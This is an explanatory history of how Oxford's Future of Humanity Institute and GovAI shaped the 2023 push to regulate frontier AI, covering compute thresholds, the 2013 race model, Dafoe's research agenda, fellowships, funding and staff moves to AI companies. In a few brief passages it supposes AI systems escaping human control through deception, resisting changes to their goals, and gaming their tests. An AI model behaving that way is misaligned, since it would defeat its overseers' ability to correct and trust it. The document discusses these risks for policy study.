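# Oxford's AI governance researchers and the 2023 agenda for regulating frontier AI

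## What the 2023 agenda was and what is claimed about Oxford

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about a year, several governments had adopted measures aimed at the most capable AI models. Seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. President Biden signed an executive order with reporting requirements on 30 October, and 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a British summit that same week. In early December, the European Union's negotiators agreed to create a separate category in the AI Act for models with "systemic risk". In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) saw these measures as a sign of a growing global consensus that the most advanced systems need special attention.

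Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek had a stake in that consensus. Both had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, and had signed a paper in July 2023 that argued for much of what followed. GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small institute at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. People inside and outside this group have since credited Oxford with a large part in the change in policy in 2023. The size of that part depends on which measures one considers and whom one counts as Oxford.

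### Five measures

"The 2023 agenda" refers to five measures that circulated together that year. Safety standards set out how a developer should assess, secure and release a model. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could evade human control or give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Reporting to government means telling officials what model a developer is training, how it protects the model from theft and what its tests found. A compute threshold limits legal duties to developers who use more than a set amount of computing in training, which exempts most developers. Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before releasing a model, or even before training one. It was the most demanding of the five measures and the one its proponents hedged most.

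The July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), shares its main title with the later article by Anderljung and Korinek but arranges this material differently. It names three building blocks: processes for writing standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Testing is part of the proposed standards. Licensing is one option for compliance, and Anderljung and colleagues thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities. A footnote gives a figure for a compute threshold as part of a suggestion about where regulators might start looking. Readers who know the American order or the European act, both of which use such a figure, might expect it to be central to the paper.

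### What a frontier model is

A foundation model is a model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The most familiar examples are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Their training usually starts with predicting the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text, and it produces a system that can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, a much wider range of tasks than a video recommendation system can do.

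Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave four examples of such capabilities: enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader with little instruction, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and escaping human control through deception. They did not think that the models then in use had reached this level, but since nobody could reliably predict which model would, they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. The definition therefore depended on a forecast of what models could do, and anyone who doubted the forecast had reason to doubt rules based on it.

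Their definition also excludes some dangerous software. Researchers had already used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it generated over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Such a system is not a foundation model, so it falls outside the definition no matter how much harm it could do. The authors thought more targeted law suited it better, since people who build a tool for finding poisons generally know its purpose.

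Governments described frontier AI differently in the Bletchley Declaration, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, as well as some narrow systems. Lang (2023), in *AI governance on a global stage*, presents the declaration alongside the other official texts of that week. Under its wording there is always a frontier, because some model is always the most advanced. The July paper's definition instead requires a model to be a plausible source of severe danger, so a year might pass in which no new model qualified. The paper acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for use in regulation.

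Training compute offered a way around the problem because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The footnote in the July paper gave 10^26 operations as an amount perhaps larger than any model had needed until then. The American executive order set its reporting threshold at the same number, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

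These are total numbers of operations, which writers on the subject often confuse with speeds. The order had a separate speed test for computer clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

The choice of threshold determines who has to comply. Anderljung and Korinek described the American threshold as higher than every model trained so far, and the European one, 10^25, as roughly level with the strongest models of late 2023. The American threshold could therefore cover only future models, while the European one could cover models already in use. They called compute a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for its risk, and expected regulators to keep adjusting what they target.

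### Duties on models and duties on uses

Most AI regulation that existed or was being debated in early 2023 applied to particular uses of AI. An employer that used software to sort job applications, or a police force that used it to match faces, would have to meet requirements because hiring and policing can harm people. The software itself faced no special requirements until someone used it for such a purpose.

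A company might train a general language model and sell access to three customers. A recruitment firm builds a screening tool on it, a student uses it to revise chemistry, and a third customer wants help with a nerve agent. Rules about particular uses would cover the recruitment firm and rightly leave the student alone. They would not cover the third customer, who works in no regulated sector and would not register with anyone. Criminal law applies to him, but it may be enforced too late. The 2023 agenda places the duty on the company that trained the model. Before any of the three customers signs up, the company has to find out whether the model can help with a nerve agent and use the answer to decide on release and safeguards.

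Anderljung and colleagues argued for the change because they thought rules for particular sectors, though valuable, would probably leave some of the gravest risks uncovered. Criminals and hostile governments, they argued, are harder to regulate than a hospital or a power company. They added that a thief can steal a model before its developer deploys it, when rules about its use do not yet apply.

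A government can combine the two approaches. Anderljung and Korinek agreed that rules on use, which intervene close to the harm, can deal with many of the problems, and pointed out that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. They compared AI regulation with aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how the airline maintains it and how passengers behave. The AI Act became a similar mixture when legislators added a special category for powerful models to a law that had originally focused on high-risk uses.

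Writing two weeks after the executive order and the Bletchley summit, Lang described the same shift in international discussion, from regulating only the uses of AI towards regulating the technology as well. Lang was uneasy about how fast this had happened. To Lang, the need to regulate frontier systems seemed to have become a foregone conclusion, while policymakers still needed to explain clearly to the public what the risk was and why these particular obligations were the right response. That demand is fair, because regulators can justify a rule on hiring software by citing an applicant it wronged, but in 2023 most of the harms that would justify a rule on frontier models had not yet occurred.

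### Who counts as the Oxford group

GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme at Oxford in 2017. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the centre under its present name in 2018, within FHI, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI's website gives 2018 as the founding year, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts ten years back, to the Yale group. The two-year difference matters when establishing who proposed something first.

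By the time of the July 2023 paper, GovAI had been outside the university for about two years. *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), a submission to the White House science office from the same month, described GovAI as a non-profit based in Oxford, which refers only to its location. The university has its own body in this field, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It is separate from GovAI, but Robert Trager co-leads the initiative, works on international governance at GovAI and signed the July paper.

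The Oxford group is therefore best defined as the people who worked at FHI or GovAI, or held a fellowship or affiliation at either, whatever post they held later. This definition is generous, and the number of Oxford authors on the July paper depends heavily on it. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation: Anderljung, Korinek, Trager and Jonas Schuett, who listed no other. Under the definition above, the count is nine, because the team page that GovAI published in 2026 names five more of the 24 as affiliates: Joslyn Barnhart, Jade Leung, Jess Whittlestone, Tantum Collins and Cullen O'Keefe.

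The difference is larger among the six lead authors, whom the paper credits with setting its direction. Two listed GovAI in 2023, and all six have a tie to it if later affiliates are included. In July 2023, however, Leung and O'Keefe worked at OpenAI and Barnhart at Google DeepMind. It is therefore accurate to describe the paper either as the work of an Oxford network or as a paper with half its lead authors at AI companies.

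The count of nine is also uncertain. It may be too high, because an affiliation in 2026 does not prove that the person had one in July 2023, although Leung's case is clear because she had helped found and lead GovAI before she joined OpenAI. It could also be too low, because the page would not show a former FHI researcher who holds no title at GovAI. The paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it.

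Including former fellows makes the group larger still. GovAI runs three-month fellowships for people new to the field, and its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives the intake as 12 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. In 2025 it was 74. Fellows have gone on to the British government's AI Safety Institute, to think tanks such as RAND and to the large AI companies. If everything former fellows do later counts as Oxford influence, that influence grows with each intake, whether or not the fellowship changed what they went on to do.

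### Three readings of the claim

People who say the 2023 agenda came from Oxford may mean any of three things. The three claims differ on what would have been missing in 2023 if the Oxford group had never existed.

One claim is that Oxford researchers originated the ideas, and that without them nobody would have had the proposals ready. The institutions have made similar claims about themselves. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, and said in its farewell statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, that it "was involved in the germination" of AI governance and several other fields. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also credits FHI's researchers with seeding entire fields. GovAI says its 2018 research agenda helped to define AI governance when the subject was new. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that they and their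 co-authors had introduced the term "frontier" AI models.

Much of this testimony comes from people with a stake in it, and it concerns a field of study and a word. The people who founded the field may not have devised the reporting duty or the compute threshold. Oxford did not invent licensing, and the July paper itself cites the licences that governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking. Applying such measures to AI models could be original to Oxford, but showing this would require a dated Oxford text for each measure and no earlier text from elsewhere.

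A more modest claim is that the group collected ideas from several sources and brought them to people who could use them. If so, the ideas would have existed without the group, but scattered, and they might have reached ministers later or in another form. The author list of the July paper fits this claim well, since it includes company researchers, academics, think-tank staff and two lawyers from a commercial firm. GovAI's annual report for 2023 fits it too, calling the paper "among the earliest and most thorough treatments" of the case for regulation rather than the first. The report also says that GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the responsible department, and that its researcher Lennart Heim's work on computing power had shaped policy in both Britain and the United States. These are GovAI's statements about itself, in a document that also asks for donations.

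The law firm Bristows wrote in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* that much of the British summit's focus drew on the July paper. That is good evidence that the paper was influential. But Bristows attributed it to researchers from AI developers and policy organisations, "including OpenAI, Deepmind and Microsoft", and did not mention Oxford in that description.

Another possibility is that governments would have done something similar anyway, and the Oxford group was one contributor among many. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that policymakers were panicking when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit in June 2023. ChatGPT had taken them by surprise, and hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. The paper was not published until July, so the published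 version cannot have prompted the summit, though it may well have influenced what people discussed there. Anderljung and Korinek also credited ChatGPT with making policymakers take notice.

Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in the annual report for 2023 that governments and companies now felt pressure to act, but that most were still unsure what to do because concrete proposals were scarce. This supports two of these readings. If the pressure came from outside, some response was likely with or without Oxford, but the shortage of proposals could have given anyone with one ready a great deal of influence over what that response contained. The answer may also differ among the five measures, because the idea of governing AI through computing power may have a quite different history from the idea of licensing it.

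## 2014 to 2018: a research field is defined at Oxford

FHI's early work on AI was about machines that nobody had built or knew how to build. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if someone built a machine far better than people at every important task. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not automatically make it kinder. Whatever its goal, it would probably have reasons to gather resources and to resist changes to that goal. These arguments concern the machine's behaviour, and they pointed first to technical research on controlling it.

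The book also deals with the people who would build the machine. A project far enough ahead of its rivals might gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. If no project did, several powerful machines and their owners would have to coexist. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) recommends the book to newcomers to the field, especially its chapters on those two possibilities, the speed of the transition and overall strategy, all topics that a political scientist can work on without knowing how to program.

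### The race model

The year before the book came out, FHI published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, each team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

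Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Each extra team lowers the safety level, because a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to lead to disaster.

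The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. When e is 1 and μ is 2, so that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as skipping every precaution, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
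| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Danger increases with the number of teams in every row. It also tends to increase when teams know more, which the authors called surprising. The reason is clearest when every team knows every team's capability, because the leader can then tell how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

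Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. When e and μ are both low, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

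Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should merge or build trust, and that researchers should favour technical approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage. They thought their model might help people who plan or regulate AI development, but it does not include a regulator. A regulator could remove the advantage of neglecting safety by binding every team to a safety standard, which is a large part of the case for the standards proposed in 2023. The finding about information is harder to reconcile with the 2023 agenda, since testing and reporting create information. In the model, the danger rises even when teams learn only their own capability. A test that showed a developer how close it was to powerful AI could therefore add to the risk even if the result stayed confidential, and publishing it would inform rivals as well.

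All of this assumes that whoever builds the first powerful AI more or less wins the race. The model is also very simple, as its authors said, and they did not test it against any real race.

### What policy should secure

By 2016 Bostrom had begun writing about public policy with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. Their paper went through several versions and titles. One version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, addressed states, AI companies, investors and non-governmental organisations. The published version is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). In it, they assumed, without arguing the point, that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what people should then want from policy.

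They wanted an answer that would be useful to people with different politics. For example, some people care a little about economic equality and others care a lot. They asked whether superintelligence should make both groups care more, or less, or about a different sort of equality, without settling which group is right. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points.

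The result was twelve desiderata, or desirable properties, under four headings. Under efficiency, they wanted fast progress, usable safety techniques, and political systems that could cope with the disruption. They also wanted someone to be able to stabilise the world if a failure to cooperate would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That might mean a single world authority, intensive global surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge.

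On allocation, they argued that everyone exposed to the risk should share in the gains, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They also thought that generosity would cost little in a very rich world. Paying every person $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require the world economy to grow by a factor of 50 to 75. If it did, they wrote, the case for such an income would be stronger than today.

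The heading on population covers the mistreatment of digital minds and the trouble democracies would face if voters could copy themselves before an election. Under the heading on process, the paper calls for decision-makers who understand the technology, can act quickly and can adapt old rules and norms.

Very little of this would have helped an official drafting a law in 2023, and Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to further research. They came closest to the 2023 agenda in wanting conditions that encourage developers to use the best available safety techniques. They also warned that governments might rush through badly conceived regulation. Some of the desiderata are in tension. The paper calls for power to stay fairly widely distributed, which is hard to reconcile with a world authority strong enough to stop any dangerous project, and it does not work out how a proposal could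 satisfy both.

### Two founding dates

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale in these years and also a research associate at FHI. While holding both posts, he gave a talk in Boston in 2017 calling for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He was speaking at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He also spoke at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) while in these posts. CISAC's abstract for the talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, already divides the subject into a technical landscape, AI politics and AI governance, close to the three parts of his later research agenda.

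GovAI grew out of this double affiliation. It names two predecessors, the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford. In May 2018, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that almost a dozen people at FHI had "recently" come together as the Center for the Governance of AI. His August 2018 agenda has the new name on its title page and the old one in a footnote, and that year's version of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paper still gives the Program as their affiliation.

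At the start of 2026, Ben Garfinkel wrote that GovAI was ten years old, counting from a less formal beginning in about 2016 rather than from the centre of 2018. He linked the founding to the premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, and to a time when the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games. He did not mention Yale in that passage, but the Yale group is the only predecessor on GovAI's own list that goes back to 2016.

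Both dates are defensible, but the earlier one isn't evidence that an idea appeared first at Oxford, because the group was at an American university in 2016, though its founder also had a post at FHI.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) acknowledges funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. On its *About us* page in early 2019, GovAI said that it advised governments and industry leaders, and that its researchers had spoken at events involving the German foreign office, the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress, among others. These talks are weak evidence of influence, but they show that the group was meeting officials more than four years before ministers took up frontier AI.

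### Misuse becomes part of the subject

The race model describes accidents caused by careless teams that don't want to hurt anyone. In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report about people who would use AI to cause harm deliberately. It was a joint effort by researchers at FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and several other institutions.

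They sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covers threats such as automated hacking and fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. A case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, describes the work in the same terms and adds that it mapped out an agenda for further research.

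The report makes four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they study and publish, and warn the people concerned when they foresee harm. The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. A wider range of experts and interested parties should join the discussion.

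None of the four recommendations would place a legal duty on a developer. They are mostly about the habits of a research community, which was reasonable in 2018, when researchers published much of the leading work openly. The threats changed less than the recommendations did. Three of the four dangerous capabilities in the July 2023 paper fit the 2018 scheme quite well. Cyberattacks are digital, biological and chemical weapons are physical, and tailored disinformation is political. The fourth, escape from human control, belongs to the older line of work that came from *Superintelligence*.

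### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe had a first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, and distinguished it from AI safety, the technical study of how to build such systems. He said he was concentrating on extreme risks and writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize them. The four risks were lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition so fierce that everyone has to sacrifice what they care about to keep up.

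He compared the field to building a new city. Somebody has to know the price and strength of steel, somebody has to deal with developers and residents who want different things, and somebody has to draw the plan.

In his discussion of the "technical landscape", Dafoe asked how fast AI would advance, whether many capabilities would arrive together, and how anyone could measure progress. He listed computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the probable main inputs to AI progress. He cited an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing used to train leading systems had been doubling every three and a half months.

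The landscape also includes the cost of safety. Dafoe set out a range of views, from those who expect safety to cost 1% to 10% as much as developing the system to those who expect it to cost more than development. Governments need to know which is right because fairly ordinary institutions may be enough if safety is cheap, but probably will not be if it is expensive and the rewards for being slightly ahead are large. He also asked whether outsiders could tell that a system was safe, since inspectors could hardly enforce an agreement otherwise.

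"AI politics" covers conflicts among people, companies and countries over AI. Within countries, Dafoe was interested in surveillance, unemployment, inequality and public opinion. In the world economy, he worried that a few companies would capture most of the gains and that countries would respond by backing national champions. He considered international security potentially the most important topic, and under it he returned to the race between AI teams. In the 2013 model, a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one, at least when the teams know each other's capabilities. Dafoe found this plausible but asked whether it held generally, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

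He then described four kinds of international body that might prevent or end a race:

- an agency that sets safety standards, which he thought feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing";
- an agency that also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does;
- a stronger body that can enforce cooperation itself;
- an authority with a monopoly on the dangerous technology, modelled on proposals for atomic energy after the Second World War.

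Dafoe called "ideal governance" the least developed part of the document. He asked which values different peoples share and what institutions could serve them. He thought safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of projects and the ability to shut them down, though several cooperating powers might achieve it without either. He also worried about such a regime falling into the wrong hands, and advised his readers to learn from political scientists, who had long studied elections, courts and the division of power, before trying to reinvent good government.

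Set against the five measures of 2023, the agenda looks like this:

| Measure in the 2023 agenda | What Dafoe already had in 2018 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | An international agency to write them | Their content, and a national version |
| Dangerous-capability testing | A call for measures that track or predict transformative capabilities, and a warning that a clever system might game its tests | A duty on developers to test before release |
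| Reporting to government | Verification of agreements, and protection for whistleblowers | A duty on companies to tell officials what they are training |
| Compute threshold | Computing power as something to measure, and as an asset that a state might close off | Any threshold |
| Licensing | The question of what legal tools a state could use to control AI companies | Any permit for training or release |

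Of the five measures, safety standards come closest to a proposal in Dafoe's document. For the other four, Dafoe raised related questions, as one should expect of a research agenda. The document is therefore not evidence that Oxford had the 2023 package ready in 2018.

The larger difference is in Dafoe's attitude to regulation. He gave little attention to ordinary national regulation of AI companies, the main subject of the 2023 agenda. The one section with "regulation" in its title is under a page long and mostly about public opinion. In it he asked whether public reactions might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", and whether politicians would start to campaign on regulating or taxing AI companies. He saw regulation there largely as something that might happen to the field, and that researchers should help policymakers handle well. He thanked Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and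 Robert Trager, among others, for comments and related work, and five years later all three signed a paper calling for government regulation.

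## 2018 to 2022: how the group trained people and where they went

Dafoe's agenda of August 2018 contained far more questions than GovAI had the staff to study. GovAI ended that year with five full-time researchers and two new project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who together filled one and a half posts. The research staff grew to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020.

This small core had a wider circle of affiliates and collaborators, 16 in 2019 and 21 in 2020, most of whom worked for other universities, companies or think tanks. Senior academics Anton Korinek, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager also visited in 2019, and Barnhart and Trager returned the next year as visiting senior researchers.

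Nine of the July 2023 paper's authors had a documented tie to Oxford by the time they signed it, or ten if Jess Whittlestone is included. Four gave GovAI as an affiliation in the paper. GovAI's 2026 team page adds five more, and its 2020 report already included four of those five: Barnhart, Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Tantum Collins (listed as Teddy). The fifth is Whittlestone, whom GovAI listed that year only under a Cambridge centre. The ninth author with a documented tie is Miles Brundage, who appears as an affiliate in the 2020 report but is not among the five on the later page.

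### Fellowships and longer posts

Around the start of 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised an internship in AI policy and governance in its newsletter. Later that year, FHI announced doctoral scholarships and a scholars' programme, which GovAI hoped would bring in more researchers. GovAI started its own fellowship in the summer of 2019, accepting five of more than 250 applicants.

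A fellow spends three months on a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people who already work in the field. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes some fellows who were extending earlier work and others who had moved into a subject entirely new to them. Emma Bluemke, who ran the programme for about two years, started with a cohort of four and very little structure, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

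GovAI doubled its intake from 12 to 24 fellows in 2023 and planned for 37 in 2024. It has published two figures for 2025 in the same document, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the section on training. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, so it accepted fewer than one in 200 on either figure.

The longer post, research scholar, is a one-year visiting position. GovAI hosted 13 scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024, and 15 in 2025. Of the first group, one went on to lead a team at the British think tank Demos, another to run a large project at RAND, and a third to found an organisation for talks between American and Chinese researchers. Lennart Heim had arrived as a winter fellow with little experience, become a scholar and then joined the staff, all within about two years.

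GovAI also arranges secondments, in which a researcher works temporarily for another institution. In 2025 it seconded people, some of them part-time, to the British technology department and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

It is hard to judge how much difference the training makes. GovAI found that about 60% of its former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, but that figure has no comparison group. An organisation that can choose five people out of 250 will probably choose some who would have done well in the field anyway, so the useful comparison would be with applicants who just missed a place. The destinations vary, and include both the large AI companies and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often sharply critical of such companies.

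### Leaving the university

In 2021 DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior post. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both jobs, and that the centre could remain part of the university only if he kept his Oxford post. In June GovAI announced that it would leave Oxford and become a non-profit.

Staff had already considered a non-profit for other reasons. It would involve much less administration, and most of GovAI's members were based outside Oxford anyway. After the move, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had more freedom to hire, raise funds and start programmes. It planned to use that freedom to train more people and develop policy.

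After leaving Oxford, GovAI needed a legal home before it could employ anyone. It used fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives a project's donations and handles its administration. Its sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, though later reports name the umbrella charity, Effective Ventures. GovAI planned to leave this arrangement in 2024, about three years after it left Oxford, and called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation.

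After GovAI said that Dafoe would stay on as co-leader, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion board, quickly objected. The reader argued that regulation of AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the question of what legal tools a state could use to control such companies, and Dafoe, an employee of one of them, would now help decide how GovAI answered it.

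GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It was aiming for a board on which none of industry, policy or academia had a majority. People with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and GovAI gave the example of a ranking of AI companies by how responsible they were. This rule works for a single publication, but it helps much less with choosing what to study, where a conflict would be harder to notice.

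The co-leadership was short. By January 2022, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president, with a seat on a new advisory board. Dafoe was still president in May 2024, while also a director at Google DeepMind, but he is not on the board that GovAI listed for 2025.

### Who paid

GovAI's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million for the whole institute. GovAI's own grants that year were $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $250,000 from a fund for AI ethics and governance, the latter for work with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. In 2020 GovAI also thanked the European Research Council, a public body.

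Leaving Oxford meant finding money quickly, and GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 for the years ahead. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the discussion board, gives running totals as of July 2022:

| Funder | Received by July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Nearly $3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, the channel for grants from the programmer Jaan Tallinn | Over $600,000 |
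| Effective Altruism Funds | Over $170,000 |

On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 80% of the money. Its real share was somewhat lower, because the entry leaves out at least two other donors, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous non-profit. GovAI said that it did not accept funding from private companies at that time and that the anonymous donor's money came from outside the AI industry.

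GovAI's ties to its funders were not only financial. Effective Altruism Funds was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, GovAI's sponsor, so the sponsor was in effect also a donor. The new advisory board included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Garfinkel was already writing internal papers on the arguments about AI risk in 2019, and Open Philanthropy, a GovAI funder, was among the first to read many of them.

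A funder in this position can shape a field without asking anyone to change their conclusions. Suppose a young researcher thinks catastrophe from AI is unlikely and wants to study how welfare offices use software to detect fraud. She is less likely to apply for a fellowship on advanced AI or to get one. That makes her less likely to join the panel that picks the next year's fellows, or to be among the experts officials call when a minister wants advice. After several years, people in the field may agree on much, and officials could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation when some of it comes from how the field recruited.

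GovAI's published accounts contain no sign that Open Philanthropy dictated a result, but GovAI would be unlikely to publish that if it had happened. There is some evidence that people in the group disagreed openly. In 2020 Garfinkel argued publicly that the classic case for AI catastrophe often relied on vague concepts and toy thought experiments, although he still thought work on AI governance was very valuable. He became acting director the following year. Taking money from AI companies, the obvious alternative, would have created a more direct conflict of interest.

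In its report for 2023, GovAI promised to find a wider range of donors and hire a full-time fundraiser. Its stated reason was resilience, since an organisation with few funders is in trouble if one leaves. It didn't discuss the effect on research. The same report announced that Open Philanthropy was about to commit enough to cover most of GovAI's expenses for another two years.

By 2025 GovAI was spending $11.9 million a year, almost twice as much as in 2024. It thanked three institutional funders, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which all belong to much the same philanthropic world. GovAI didn't say how much each gave, so it is unclear whether it had become more or less dependent on the largest.

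### Where people went before mid-2023

Published records show each person in the new job by the date given below, but some people moved earlier. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

| Person | Place in the Oxford group | Went to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | FHI researcher, later GovAI affiliate | OpenAI | By 2019 |
| Carrick Flynn, Helen Toner, Remco Zwetsloot | GovAI researchers or affiliates | CSET | By 2020 |
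| Cullen O'Keefe | Author of GovAI reports, later affiliate | OpenAI | By 2020 |
| Peter Cihon | Author of GovAI reports, later affiliate | GitHub | By 2020 |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director | DeepMind | 2021 |
| Markus Anderljung | Project manager, later head of policy | Cabinet Office, on secondment | 2022 |
| Anne le Roux | Head of operations, later of partnerships | Anthropic | Early 2023 |
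| Toby Shevlane | Researcher from 2019 | Google DeepMind | By May 2023 |
| Jade Leung | Project manager and doctoral researcher | OpenAI | By July 2023 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Visiting senior researcher | Google DeepMind | By July 2023 |

Seven of these twelve people went to OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the three companies that frontier AI regulation would affect most. Not all of them did research there. Le Roux, for example, became chief of staff to Anthropic's president.

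People could work for the companies GovAI studied and still belong to the group. Brundage, O'Keefe and Cihon stayed on its list of affiliates after they had company jobs. The table omits Collins and another affiliate, Andrew Trask, because the 2020 report lists them at DeepMind and GovAI at the same time and doesn't make clear whether either moved from one to the other.

Brundage, Leung, O'Keefe and Barnhart had all worked with GovAI before they signed the July 2023 paper as company employees. When they and GovAI's researchers agreed that governments should regulate frontier models, the agreement was partly among former colleagues, so it counts for less than if two separate groups had reached the same view. Their job histories alone don't show why they agreed. The Oxford group may have carried its ideas into the companies, the companies may have hired people whose ideas they found acceptable,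 or the new employees may have adjusted their views once there.

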